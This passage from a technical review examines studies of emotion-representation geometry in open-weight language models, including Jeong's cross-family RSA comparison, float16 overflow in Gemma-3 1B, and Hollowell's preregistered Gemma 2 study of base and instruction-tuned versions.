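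| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 13 (54%), 11 (46%) | 0.854, 0.808 | 0.123, 0.118 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 11, 11 (39%) | 0.649, 0.627 | 0.104, 0.103 | 0.918 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7B | 13, 13 (41%) | 0.532, 0.491 | 0.097, 0.093 | 0.985 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 12, 12 (38%) | 0.642, 0.680 | 0.096, 0.106 | 0.950 |

### Agreement between families

The five tuned models other than Gemma-3 form ten pairs, with RSA scores from 0.742 (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) to 0.919 (the two Llamas) and a mean of 0.834. Scores for the base models span a similar range. Scores are not noticeably higher for larger models. The three pairs in which both models have under 4 billion parameters average 0.825, and the seven pairs that include a 7B or 8B model average 0.838.

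Jeong describes the five geometries as nearly identical and suggests that such scores would be high even for one model retrained from different random seeds. The study includes no retrained models, so it can't support that comparison. A rho of 0.742 shows substantial agreement but is well short of identity, since the two rankings share only about 55% of their variance ($0.742^2 = 0.55$).

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of layers. The pair with the lowest score has the selected layers that are farthest apart in relative depth (54% and 38%), while the pair with the highest score has layers at almost the same depth (39% and 38%). Comparing the models at several fixed depths would show how much the choice of layers affects the scores.

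It is also unclear how much of the agreement concerns emotion. All twelve models read the same passages, probably only three per emotion, as in Jeong's earlier study, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026). With so few passages, an emotion's average vector also reflects their events and wording. If the passages for "guilty" and "sad" described similar events, every competent model might place those two emotions close together.

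In the earlier study, Jeong checked the passages with a separate emotion classifier. It matched the intended label for 14 of 15 passages about basic emotions, but only 13 of 45 about subtler ones. Jeong attributes the low agreement on subtler emotions to the classifier having only seven categories. That explanation is reasonable, but most of the emotions still lack an independent check. Giving two models different passages about the same emotions would separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of the specific texts.

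Another possibility is that the models mainly agree about which emotions are pleasant. Suppose 10 emotions are pleasant and 11 unpleasant, and both models place every mixed pair farther apart than every pair of the same kind. Suppose also that their rankings are otherwise unrelated. Mixed pairs make up 110 of the 210, or 52%, and the rank correlation is

$$\rho \approx 1 - (0.52^3 + 0.48^3) \approx 0.75.$$

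A shared distinction between pleasant and unpleasant emotions could therefore be enough to produce a score close to the lowest in the study. Real models probably don't separate the two groups so cleanly, and a score of 0.92 requires agreement on more than this distinction. Computing rho separately within each group would show how much finer structure the models share.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions

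The five base–tuned pairs outside Gemma-3 have scores from 0.918 to 0.985. Their mean is 0.950, although Jeong's text gives 0.927. Tuning therefore mostly preserved the order of distances, as expected when the tuned model starts from the base model's weights. It had no consistent effect on anisotropy, which rose in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and fell in the other three.

Jeong did not measure how much a model's RDM changes with a new set of passages, so it is hard to say whether the gap between scores of 0.918 and 0.985 reflects different amounts of change from tuning. The tuned Llama 3.2 is about as similar to the tuned Llama 3.1 (0.919) as to its own base version (0.918). Jeong takes the match between the Llamas as a sign that a family's geometry persists across sizes. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single pair of releases from one developer.

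Jeong attributes the changes seen after tuning to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. But the models were tuned in different ways, some with a combination of supervised examples and a more direct form of preference training. Jeong compares released versions of the models, so the changes can't be attributed to any one training method.

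### Does geometry change with size?

Across the twelve models, the Spearman correlation with parameter count is −0.82 for anisotropy and −0.89 for RDM spread. Jeong reports p-values of 0.0011 and 0.0001. These assume independent models, but the twelve are six pairs of close relatives. The Gemma-3 pair, which is the smallest, also has the two most extreme values on both measures.

Leaving out Gemma-3 gives ten models. Their size ranks are 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 9.5, each shared by two models. After subtracting the average rank from both lists, the products of size rank and anisotropy rank sum to −56, and the squares sum to 80 and 82.5. The correlation is therefore

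$$\rho = \frac{-56}{\sqrt{80 \times 82.5}} \approx -0.69.$$

Averaging each base model with its tuned version removes the duplication and leaves six cases:

| Release | Size rank | Mean anisotropy | Anisotropy rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 1 | 0.990 | 6 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2 | 0.839 | 5 | 9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 3 | 0.831 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 0.638 | 2 | 4 |
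| Mistral 7B | 5 | 0.512 | 1 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 0.661 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences sum to 64, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 64}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx -0.83.$$

The correlation hardly changes, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Of the 720 possible orderings of six items, 42 give a correlation at least this strong in one direction or the other, so the exact p-value is 0.058. The same calculations for RDM spread complete the comparison:

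| Cases | Anisotropy and size | Spread and size |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve models | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Ten models, without Gemma-3 | −0.69 | −0.81 |
| Six release averages | −0.83 (p = 0.058) | −0.94 (p = 0.017) |
| Five release averages, without Gemma-3 | −0.70 (p = 0.23) | −0.90 (p = 0.083) |

The trend in spread is thus better supported than the trend in anisotropy, but size may not be the cause of either. The two Llamas are the only models from the same line, and the larger one has slightly higher average anisotropy (0.661 against 0.638). In the survey by Holmström and colleagues, BLOOM-560M, one of the smallest models, had the weakest cone. In the earlier emotion study, Jeong found no consistent effect of size on how well emotion vectors separate.

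Jeong writes that spread rises and emotions become more differentiated as models grow, but the table shows spread falling. Jeong defines high spread as good differentiation, so the smallest model would differentiate emotions best and the largest models would be among the worst.

It makes more sense to interpret the spreads in the table using the formula that links spread to effective dimension. If the centred vectors have equal lengths, the spreads correspond to about 6 effective dimensions in Gemma-3 base, 13 in Gemma-3 tuned and 15 to 17 in the other ten models, out of a possible 20. The larger models' emotion vectors therefore vary in slightly more directions. This could result from finer distinctions between emotions or from details of individual passages, which push each average in its own direction.

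### Why Gemma-3 1B is different

The base version of Gemma-3 1B has the highest anisotropy in the study and twice the next-highest spread. Its RSA scores with all eleven other models, including its own tuned version, are between 0.17 and 0.25. The tuned version scores between 0.527 and 0.625 with the tuned models of the other five families. The base version's hidden states contain NaN ("not a number", the value software returns for an undefined calculation) from about layer 12 of 26 onward.

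Jeong suggests that the base model's emotion geometry is unformed and that instruction tuning organises it, while the other families already have an organised geometry that tuning does not change. Jeong presents this as a hypothesis because it rests on one release. There is stronger evidence for two other explanations, half-precision arithmetic and a few very large coordinates.

#### Numbers too large for half precision

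Jeong used float16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504, whereas bfloat16 can hold numbers up to about $10^{38}$. *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025), by the fine-tuning software developer Unsloth, reported that activations in all Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B exceed the float16 limit. For this reason, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues ran every Gemma 3 model in 32-bit precision in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). They found that the largest activations in Gemma 3 1B grow from layer to layer, which fits a failure partway through the network.

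A number above the limit becomes infinity. The next normalisation step then divides infinity by infinity, which gives NaN, and attention spreads the NaN to later tokens. Hidden states in earlier Gemma models have a similar range. In Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), the average length of the hidden states in Gemma 2 27B grows from about 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes running Gemma-2 models in bfloat16 to avoid NaN states.

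The failure therefore comes from the arithmetic, not from what the model has learned. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) used the same base model in 64-bit precision and obtained usable states at layer 13, within the range of layers where Jeong's run failed. Jeong's earlier study also reports an ordinary result at the base model's middle layer. That study used an Nvidia graphics card and the later run used an Apple computer, so the failure may depend partly on hardware and software.

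This undermines the comparison between the two versions of Gemma-3. The search for the best layer could cover only about the first 12 layers of the base model, and it selected layer 9. For the tuned model it selected layer 15, which was not available in the base model. Jeong counts the move from layer 9 to layer 15 as an effect of tuning, but the NaN values alone could have caused it. The score of 0.190 between the versions also compares states at 35% and 58% of depth. In the other families, the layers selected for the two versions were the same or two apart.

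The values at layer 9 are finite, so overflow doesn't explain the unusual geometry there. Rounding is also unlikely to explain it, because rounding errors are small compared with the variation between hidden states, as calculated earlier. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* states that precision usually affects geometric measures at about the third significant figure.

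#### A few dominant coordinates

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of very large coordinates in this family. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, they averaged the difference between hidden states for negated and plain sentences in each of four languages, then compared the resulting vectors between languages. In each tuned Gemma-3 model, one coordinate was hundreds or thousands of times larger than the median coordinate.

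| Tuned model | Largest coordinate, relative to the median | Its share of squared length | Mean cosine between languages | After setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 525 times | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 2,093 times | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2,198 times | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 times | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

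These vectors are differences between states, so any constant offset has already cancelled. The coordinate still dominates the cosine because it varies so much between inputs, and centring would not fix that. It made the languages look more alike in the two larger Gemma models and less alike in the 1B model.

The coordinate had almost no effect on negation. When Nguyen and colleagues used the difference vectors to add or remove a "not" in translations, setting the coordinate to zero changed the success rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the 1B model. Owen and colleagues got a similar result when they set the very large activations in base Gemma-3 1B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 9.79 to 10.21. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same change raised perplexity from 9.07 to 6,249. Large coordinates can therefore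 dominate cosines in Gemma-3 1B while contributing little to its predictions.

Jeong's use of the final token adds to the risk. Owen and colleagues report that very large activations typically occur at certain tokens, including punctuation marks. If Jeong's passages end in full stops, every emotion vector comes from such a token.

A rough calculation shows that a single coordinate could produce both the high spread and the low RSA scores. Let it account for a share $f$ of each centred vector's squared length, with a sign $s_i = \pm 1$ that has nothing to do with emotion. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between emotions $i$ and $j$ over the remaining coordinates, the full cosine is

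$$\cos_{ij} = f s_i s_j + (1-f)\, c_{ij}.$$

If $c_{ij}$ has a spread of 0.13, as in Qwen 2.5, the overall spread is about $\sqrt{f^2 + (1-f)^2 \times 0.13^2}$, which reaches Gemma-3's 0.333 when $f$ is 0.32. The first term divides the pairs into two groups of about equal size, and only the ranks within each group still depend on emotion. This halves Spearman's rho with any other model. If the remaining geometry matched the other families as well as tuned Gemma-3 does, with a mean rho of 0.575, the score would fall to about 0.29, or somewhat lower if the coordinate took intermediate values. The observed scores are 0.17 to 0.25.

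This calculation shows that an ordinary emotion geometry could be present but hidden, not that one is, and Nguyen and colleagues measured the tuned version rather than the base one. Jeong suggests that noise has swamped the base model's RDM, but independent noise in many coordinates would make all the emotions about equally far apart, so the spread would be small. A high spread is therefore better evidence for some dominant direction than for general noise.

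Jeong also takes the similarity of the eleven low scores as a sign of noise, but they would probably be similar even without noise, because ten of the eleven other models resemble one another. An RDM that correlates weakly with one of those ten will tend to have a similar correlation with the rest.

#### An unformed representation

Two other findings weaken the case for an unformed geometry. The base model is a competent language model, with a perplexity close to that of Llama 3.2 1B in Owen and colleagues' tests, although the comparison is approximate because the two models have different vocabularies. Hollowell found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B, from the previous generation, already has an organised emotion geometry that changes little with tuning.

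Jeong's earlier study gives a mean cosine of 0.598 between the base model's emotion vectors at the middle layer, within the range of 0.596 to 0.668 found for the other models with the same method. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may mostly result from how the vectors were computed. They appear to be differences from a neutral average, and when points are all equally far apart, the vectors from one of them to any two others have a cosine of exactly 0.5.

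Jeong's remaining evidence comes from steering, which means adding an emotion vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. Jeong reports that tuning moved Gemma-3 from an "explosive" response to a "surgical" one, in which the text stays coherent and takes on the emotion. In the earlier study, both the base and tuned versions fell into a third category, "repetitive collapse". Jeong later describes the base model's output as repeating single words such as "contemplation", which also fits that category. The change in labels is therefore weak evidence.

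Jeong recommends extracting the base model's vectors again in bfloat16 or 32-bit precision, but no such result appears to have been published as of December 2026. The 32-bit format would be better because bfloat16 rounds more coarsely. A useful test would compare the base and tuned versions at the same layers, before and after setting the largest coordinates to zero. If the base model still had a low RSA score with every other model, Jeong's hypothesis would be much stronger.

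### A warning threshold of 0.95

Jeong recommends publishing each model's anisotropy alongside its RSA scores, and treating a score as unreliable if either model's anisotropy is above about 0.95. Publishing the value is sensible and takes little effort, but the threshold has weak support. No model in the study has an anisotropy between 0.854 and 0.982, so any cut-off in that range would sort the models the same way. Tuned Gemma-3, which Jeong calls borderline, is above the threshold, yet its RSA scores with the other tuned families are all over 0.5. Base Gemma-3 is therefore the only clear failure, and it has the other problems described above.

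The threshold would flag many ordinary models in other studies, including the OPT and Qwen3 models that Holmström and colleagues measured. Wagh and Singh report a value of about 0.99 for BERT models. Jeong's RDMs also use centred vectors, which high anisotropy does not necessarily affect.

A single coordinate can dominate the RDM even when anisotropy is low. If the coordinate is large and positive for half the inputs and large and negative for the other half, it barely affects the mean cosine. Anisotropy also doesn't show whether there are enough passages to estimate the emotion vectors accurately.

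Researchers could check for dominant coordinates directly by reporting the largest share of squared length that any one coordinate has in the centred vectors, as Nguyen and colleagues did for their difference vectors. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) also measures this dominance with a single number. In its tests on nineteen text encoders, removing the outlier coordinates showed that they caused the performance gap between cosine and rank-based similarity.

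To check for sampling error, researchers could divide each emotion's passages into two sets, build an RDM from each set and correlate the two RDMs. A low correlation would show that the RDM depends heavily on the choice of passages, whatever the model's anisotropy. With only three passages per emotion, one set would contain a single passage, so this check would need more passages.

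## A preregistered comparison of Gemma 2 models

In October 2026, Hollowell published a comparison of models from a single family, which avoids most of the differences that complicate Jeong's comparison. The study covers Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each size. All six models read the same texts, and Hollowell chose the layer by a fixed rule and recorded the predictions before collecting any data from five of the six models. Strictly, only the 2B models are small, though the 9B models come close.

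### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

The method comes from Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who in April 2026 described vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell first repeated the descriptive part of that work on base Gemma 2 27B, in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (September 2026). Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new ones. Claude wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion and 205,200 in total. Jeong probably had three passages per emotion. Hollowell read 300 of the new stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

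Hollowell averages the hidden states over each emotion's stories and subtracts the corpus mean to get a vector for each emotion. To clean these vectors, Hollowell runs 500 emotionally neutral dialogues through the same model, finds the principal components that carry half of their variance, and removes those directions from every emotion vector. The removed directions probably reflect things like word frequency, length and formatting, though Hollowell did not check.

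In base Gemma 2 27B, the first principal component of the 171 vectors explained 26.7% of their variance, compared with about 27% in Claude. An emotion's position on this component correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant the emotion is), compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second component correlated at 0.67 with ratings of arousal (how energised the emotion is), but only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated.

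The October study applies the same procedure to all six models. The two-thirds rule for choosing a layer gives layer 17 in the 2B models, layer 28 of 42 in the 9B models and layer 31 of 46 in the 27B models.

### Fixing the noise floors in advance

Preregistration means filing a study's hypotheses, design and planned analysis with a public time stamp before running it. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer explain in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) that this lets readers distinguish tests of a prediction from patterns that researchers noticed afterwards. The practice was rare in natural language processing at the time, and a search of the field's main archive found four papers that mentioned it.

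Hollowell locked the registration on 20 July 2026, after getting the results for base 27B. The registration listed the measures, the predicted direction of each change, and, for most measures, a noise floor below which a change would not count.

| Measure | Floor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.15 | One standard error with 45 rated emotions |
| A component's share of variance | 1.0 percentage point | A one-point mismatch between a caption and a figure in the Claude study |
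| Cosine between nine pairs of similar emotions | 0.03 | A judgement about resampling variation |
| Agreement of the geometry across layers | 0.01 | A margin on a quantity that reproduces almost exactly |
| Agreement between groupings of emotions | 0.51 | Two standard deviations below the mean of 20 clustering runs on base 27B |

The first floor comes from Fisher's transformation, $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which gives a correlation over $n$ items a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The difference between two independent correlations over 45 emotions has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/42} = 0.22$ on the $z$ scale. Near $r = 0.6$, this is about 0.14 in $r$, which Hollowell rounded up.

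Some of these floors are far above the noise. When Hollowell resampled the stories, the first component's share of variance had a standard deviation of 0.09 points, so the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 0.13 points. A change of 0.9 points, about seven times that, would still count as null. The floors therefore mark the smallest change Hollowell was prepared to call an effect, and a result below the floor isn't evidence that nothing changed.

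The registration also left some choices open, including which measures to put in each group of tests and which models to compare when testing for an effect of model size. Hollowell settled these choices in the grading code of 25 July, which tests for that effect by comparing only the 2B and 27B models. By then Hollowell had extracted the vectors and seen each model's values but had not graded any comparison. These choices are therefore less protected than the floors against influence from the data.

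### Agreement of 0.99 and a real difference

For each model, Hollowell built a table of the cosine similarities between all 171 emotion vectors. The RSA score is the cosine between two models' tables. Three of the nine comparisons were between the base and tuned versions of a model at the same size. The other six were between models of different sizes, three among the base models and three among the tuned ones. The scores ranged from 0.9917 to 0.9964.

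Hollowell checked how much of the shortfall from 1 could come from the choice of stories by drawing 1,200 stories per emotion with replacement and recomputing the vectors, 1,000 times for each model. The results formed 500 pairs of tables per model, and in every model 95% of the pairs agreed at 0.9976 or better. Hollowell measured this reference after computing the scores between models but before grading them, so unlike the other floors, it was not fixed in advance.

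Even the two closest models have a shortfall of 0.0036, which exceeds the reference of 0.0024 from resampling. The largest shortfall, 0.0083, is about 3.5 times the reference. The test is also stricter than necessary, because the resampled tables come from different draws of stories, whereas the six models all read the same stories and so share much of the sampling error. A new set of similar stories would therefore be unlikely to remove the differences between models. However, resampling stories doesn't measure how much two training runs of the same model would differ, and nobody has retrained Gemma 2 to measure this.

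The differences are also small, but zero is a poor baseline for judging a score of 0.99. The September replication provides a better one. Hollowell built emotion vectors for base 27B from the model's input embeddings, without running any layers, and the table from these vectors scored 0.882 against the one from layer 31. Averaging the fixed vectors of the words in the stories is therefore enough for a score near 0.9. The largest difference between two Gemma models is about 7% of the gap between those embeddings and layer 31.

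### Why 0.99 is not comparable with a Spearman rho

Jeong's scores for base and tuned versions, outside Gemma-3, were 0.918 to 0.985. It would be a mistake to conclude that tuning changed Gemma 2 less, because the two studies score agreement differently. Hollowell takes the cosine between tables without first subtracting each table's mean. If $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the means of the two lists of entries, $s_u$ and $s_v$ their standard deviations and $r$ their Pearson correlation, that cosine is

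$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\bar u \bar v + s_u s_v r}{\sqrt{(\bar u^2 + s_u^2)(\bar v^2 + s_v^2)}}.$$

When the means are large compared with the spreads, the score is close to 1 whatever $r$ is. Suppose the tables held cosine distances with a mean of about 1 and a spread of about 0.35, which is roughly what the effective dimensions of these vectors imply. Two unrelated tables would then score 0.89, and two tables with a correlation of 0.9917 would score 0.999.

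This inflation does not affect Hollowell's tables because they contain similarities between centred vectors, and these similarities average close to zero. The score is therefore almost the same as Pearson's correlation. In the September study, switching to Pearson for comparisons between layers changed the values by at most about 0.00004.

Pearson's correlation still differs from Spearman's rho because it gives most weight to extreme entries, such as the cosine of 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared" in base 27B. Spearman's rho also depends on the order of thousands of pairs with intermediate values, which small errors can rearrange. Jeong's averages over a few passages are also noisier, which lowers any score. Comparing the two studies would require computing both scores on the same vectors.

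### Predictions about which models are most alike

Hollowell predicted that base–tuned pairs would agree more closely than pairs of models of different sizes. They did not, as agreement for the three base–tuned pairs fell within the range for the six different-size pairs.

The same was true of the plane formed by the first two components. For each pair of models, Hollowell rotated one model's plane onto the other's and measured the remaining mismatch. In eight of the nine comparisons it was 0.016 to 0.049, well above the 0.0070 expected from resampling. In the ninth, between the tuned 9B and 27B models, it was 0.0048. On this measure, those two models are closer to each other than any tuned model is to its own base version.

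Hollowell also sorted each model's emotions into ten families with a clustering algorithm and compared the groupings, using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. All nine scores, from 0.53 to 0.81, were above the registered floor of 0.51. Rerunning the algorithm on a single model with a new random start gave only 0.66 to 0.72, so the boundaries between families are unstable even within one model. The lowest-scoring pair, the base 2B and 27B models, would have failed if Hollowell had set the floor by applying the same rule to later clustering runs, which would have put it at 0.54.

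### Predicting one model's vectors from another's

If two models arrange the emotions alike, a rotation should carry one set of vectors onto the other. Hollowell tested this on emotions that the rotation had not been fitted to:

1. Split the 171 emotions at random into five groups.
2. Using four of the groups, fit a map from one model to the other that consists of one rotation, possibly with a reflection, and one overall rescaling.
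3. Apply the map to each emotion in the fifth group and find the nearest of the second model's 171 vectors.
4. Repeat until every emotion has been in the fifth group once, and count how often the nearest vector belongs to the same emotion.

Only two of the 5,130 predictions across all 30 ordered pairs of models were wrong. All 171 predictions from base 2B to base 27B, whose vectors are twice as wide, were right, and the median cosine between a predicted vector and the true one was 0.972. None of 10,000 shuffles of the emotion labels did as well.

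After Hollowell removed each model's valence–arousal plane, the map from base 2B to base 27B still identified 96.5% of the emotions, so these models share much more than the two main axes. This addresses one doubt about Jeong's results, that models might be similar mainly in which emotions they represent as pleasant.

But the models had also been given the same stories, so their vectors could share details of the plots. Hollowell therefore split the 100 topics in half and took each model's vectors from a different half. Accuracy fell to between 87% and 92%. Mapping a model to itself across the two halves gave almost the same range, 88% to 92%, so nearly all of the loss came from changing the topics rather than the model.

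A simpler method, with no language model or fitted map, did equally well. Hollowell represented each emotion by the words in its stories, ignoring their order, and matched emotions between the two halves. This got 87.7% right in one direction and 88.3% in the other, and removing the names of the emotions made no difference. The stories for each emotion evidently have a distinctive vocabulary that carries over to new topics. Any model that preserves differences in vocabulary could pass the mapping test, so passing it doesn't show that two models share a more abstract concept of each emotion.

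The input embeddings support this reading. Maps fitted only to vectors from the embedding tables identified every held-out emotion in all 30 ordered pairs. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reached a similar conclusion using different stories about twelve emotions, written by another language model that was told never to name the emotion. Averages of fixed word vectors still separated each emotion from the other eleven, scoring a story about the right emotion above a story about a different one 84% to 88% of the time, where chance is 50%.

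The correlation with human valence ratings rises from about 0.5 in the embedding table to between 0.71 and 0.78 at the chosen layer, and the correlation with arousal ratings rises from under 0.2 to between 0.36 and 0.67. Arousal therefore depends much more than valence on processing words in context.

### Larger models spread the variance more widely

Hollowell predicted that the first component's share of variance would rise modestly with size. It fell instead.

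| Model | First component's share (base, tuned) | Participation ratio (base, tuned) | Correlation with valence (base, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 31.6%, 31.9% | 6.90, 6.88 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| 9B | 29.8%, 29.2% | 7.34, 7.61 | 0.72, 0.78 |
| 27B | 26.7%, 27.3% | 8.39, 8.27 | 0.72, 0.77 |

The share fell from 2B to 27B by 4.9 points in the base models and 4.6 in the tuned ones, more than four times the floor and about 39 standard errors. The participation ratio rose by about 1.5. Because the prediction was preregistered, Hollowell could not claim afterward that the theory had always implied the fall.

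The result agrees with the fall in RDM spread across Jeong's models. The formula linking the participation ratio to the spread implies that a rise in the ratio from 6.90 to 8.39 lowers the spread of 171 equally long vectors from about 0.37 to 0.34. Hollowell's data also show why a falling spread need not mean that emotions become harder to tell apart. A classifier that assigned new stories to the nearest of the 171 emotion averages was about equally accurate at every model size. From 2B to 27B, its accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points in the base models and fell by 0.3 points in the tuned ones.

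The correlation between the first component and valence hardly changed with model size. The correlation with arousal rose by 0.17 in the base models and 0.22 in the tuned ones. These increases are above the floor but were not significant in the registered test, and the increase in the base models nearly disappears if the 2B model is read one layer later.

The 39 standard errors measure uncertainty about the stories. They show that these particular models differ, but each size is represented by a single training run, and the runs differ in more than size. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, the 2B and 9B models learned by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token. The 27B model learned by ordinary next-token prediction. The 2B, 9B and 27B models were trained on 2, 8 and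 13 trillion tokens, respectively.

Distillation can't explain the whole trend, because 1.8 points of the fall in the base models and 2.7 in the tuned ones came between 2B and 9B, which were both distilled. But the 9B model was trained on four times as much text as the 2B model, so that part of the fall can't be attributed to size alone.

The geometry also settled later in the 27B models than in the smaller ones. Hollowell compared each layer's table with the one at the chosen layer and looked for the point where agreement reached 0.97 and stayed there for three layers. This happened at about a quarter of depth in the 2B and 9B models but at half depth in both 27B models. Only the 2B and 9B models were distilled, so the difference in training is as good an explanation as size.

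### What instruction tuning changed

Google tuned the Gemma 2 models on example responses, mostly written by a larger model, then applied RLHF and averaged the models from different runs. Each change below is the tuned model's value minus the base model's at the chosen layer, with changes in variance share given in percentage points.

| Measure | 2B | 9B | 27B | Average | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
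| Correlation with valence | +0.054 | +0.062 | +0.052 | +0.056 | 0.15 |
| Correlation with arousal | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.089 | −0.083 | 0.15 |
| First component's share | +0.27 | −0.69 | +0.54 | +0.04 | 1.0 |
| Second component's share | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 1.0 |
| Third component's share | −0.20 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.15 | 1.0 |
| Cosine between similar emotions | +0.001 | 0.000 | +0.006 | +0.002 | 0.03 |

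For every registered measure with a floor, the change stayed within that floor at each size and on average. Yet several changes have the same sign at all three sizes. Hollowell had predicted that tuning would raise both correlations, but the arousal correlation fell at every size.

The floor for correlations was calculated as if the base and tuned models had been scored against different emotions, but both were scored against the same 45. Hollowell therefore ran an unregistered check that resampled those 45 emotions, using the same draw for every model. The 95% interval was +0.030 to +0.091 for the change in valence and −0.129 to −0.045 for arousal, and neither includes zero. The fall in the second component's share was also highly significant. Tuning therefore probably shifted the geometry slightly in a consistent direction, but by less than the minimum Hollowell had set.

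Some emotions also moved farther than others. Hollowell aligned the valence–arousal planes of each base and tuned model and ranked the emotions by how far they had moved. The rankings at 2B and 27B had a Spearman correlation of 0.81. "Regretful" and "guilty" were among the six emotions that moved farthest at every size, and "remorseful" was among the top thirteen. A regression did not support the explanation that tuning mainly affects moral emotions about oneself, but it included only seven such emotions, so it could have missed even a large effect.

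### Change at different depths

In an analysis that was not preregistered, Hollowell compared the base and tuned tables at every layer and defined the change as one minus their Pearson correlation. The average change is small in each third of the network but increases with depth.

| Models | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.0042 | 0.0055 | 0.0075 |
| 9B | 0.0034 | 0.0055 | 0.0073 |
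| 27B | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0213 |
| 27B, without the last two layers | 0.0100 | 0.0142 | 0.0043 |

The late rise at 27B comes entirely from the last two layers. The change is 0.0056 at layer 43, then 0.0882 at layer 44 and 0.1755 at layer 45. Without those two layers, the late third of the 27B models changes less than the early third.

At layer 45, the base version's geometry departs from that of its preceding layers much more than the tuned version's does. This layer also explains why one registered measure outside the chosen layer, the only one to do so, exceeded its floor. That measure, the average agreement between tables from the second half of the network, was 0.949 in base 27B and at least 0.992 in the other five models. Leaving out layer 45 raises base 27B to 0.994 and removes the apparent effect of tuning. Hollowell extracted the layer twice more and found the same divergence both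 times, so it is a property of the model, but its cause is unknown.

### The 9B models before and after centring

Tuning could change how strongly the model's hidden states point towards each emotion when it reads ordinary text, even if the relations between emotions stay the same. To check this, Hollowell measured the cosine similarity between the tuned model's 171 emotion vectors, before cleaning, and the average hidden state of each of the 500 neutral dialogues in both the base and the tuned model. Averaging these similarities over the dialogues gives each model 171 values, one per emotion.

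| Models | Correlation between base and tuned profiles | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.9967 | 0.833 |
| 9B | 0.9993 | −0.121 |
| 27B | 0.9987 | 0.954 |

The 9B pair goes from the highest agreement to none at all once Hollowell subtracts each model's mean hidden state before taking the cosines. The algebra shows why this can happen. If $e$ is an emotion vector and $h_1, \dots, h_N$ are the hidden states for the dialogues, the emotion's reading is

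$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(e, h_i) = \frac{e}{\|e\|} \cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|}.$$

All 171 readings therefore depend on the single vector $m$. Before centring, its length is about 0.94, which corresponds to an anisotropy of about 0.88 among the dialogues. The near-perfect correlations mostly mean that the base and tuned models have a similar average hidden state.

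Centred hidden states add up to zero. If they all had the same length, $m$ would be zero and so would every reading. Because the lengths differ, $m$ has a length of about 0.02, and a few coordinates with high variance can determine its direction. In the 9B models, removing the most variable coordinate raises the correlation from −0.121 to 0.77. Removing the top two raises it to 0.92, and removing the top 21 of the 3,584 raises it to 0.96. Removing 21 random coordinates had no comparable effect in any of 200 draws.

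So −0.121 is poor evidence that tuning rearranged the 9B model's response to emotion, and 0.9993 is equally poor evidence that tuning preserved it, because both come from averaging over the dialogues before comparing the models. A more informative test would correlate each emotion's 500 centred readings in the base model with its 500 in the tuned model. This would show, for example, whether the same dialogues score high on "guilty" before and after tuning.

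## Geometry followed through pretraining and post-training

A base model and its tuned version are only two points in a long training process. If a measure has the same value in both, it may never have changed, or it may have risen and then fallen back. Some developers also publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Pythia-1.4B, for example, has 154, from the random starting weights to the end of the run.

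In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used training checkpoints to follow Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo-2. They ran 15,000 web passages through each checkpoint and took the last-layer hidden state of each passage's final token.

### Effective rank and eigenspectrum decay

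Both of their measures start from the variances $\lambda_i$ of the centred states along their principal directions. Let $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ be the share of variance along direction $i$. The effective rank, which they call RankMe, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

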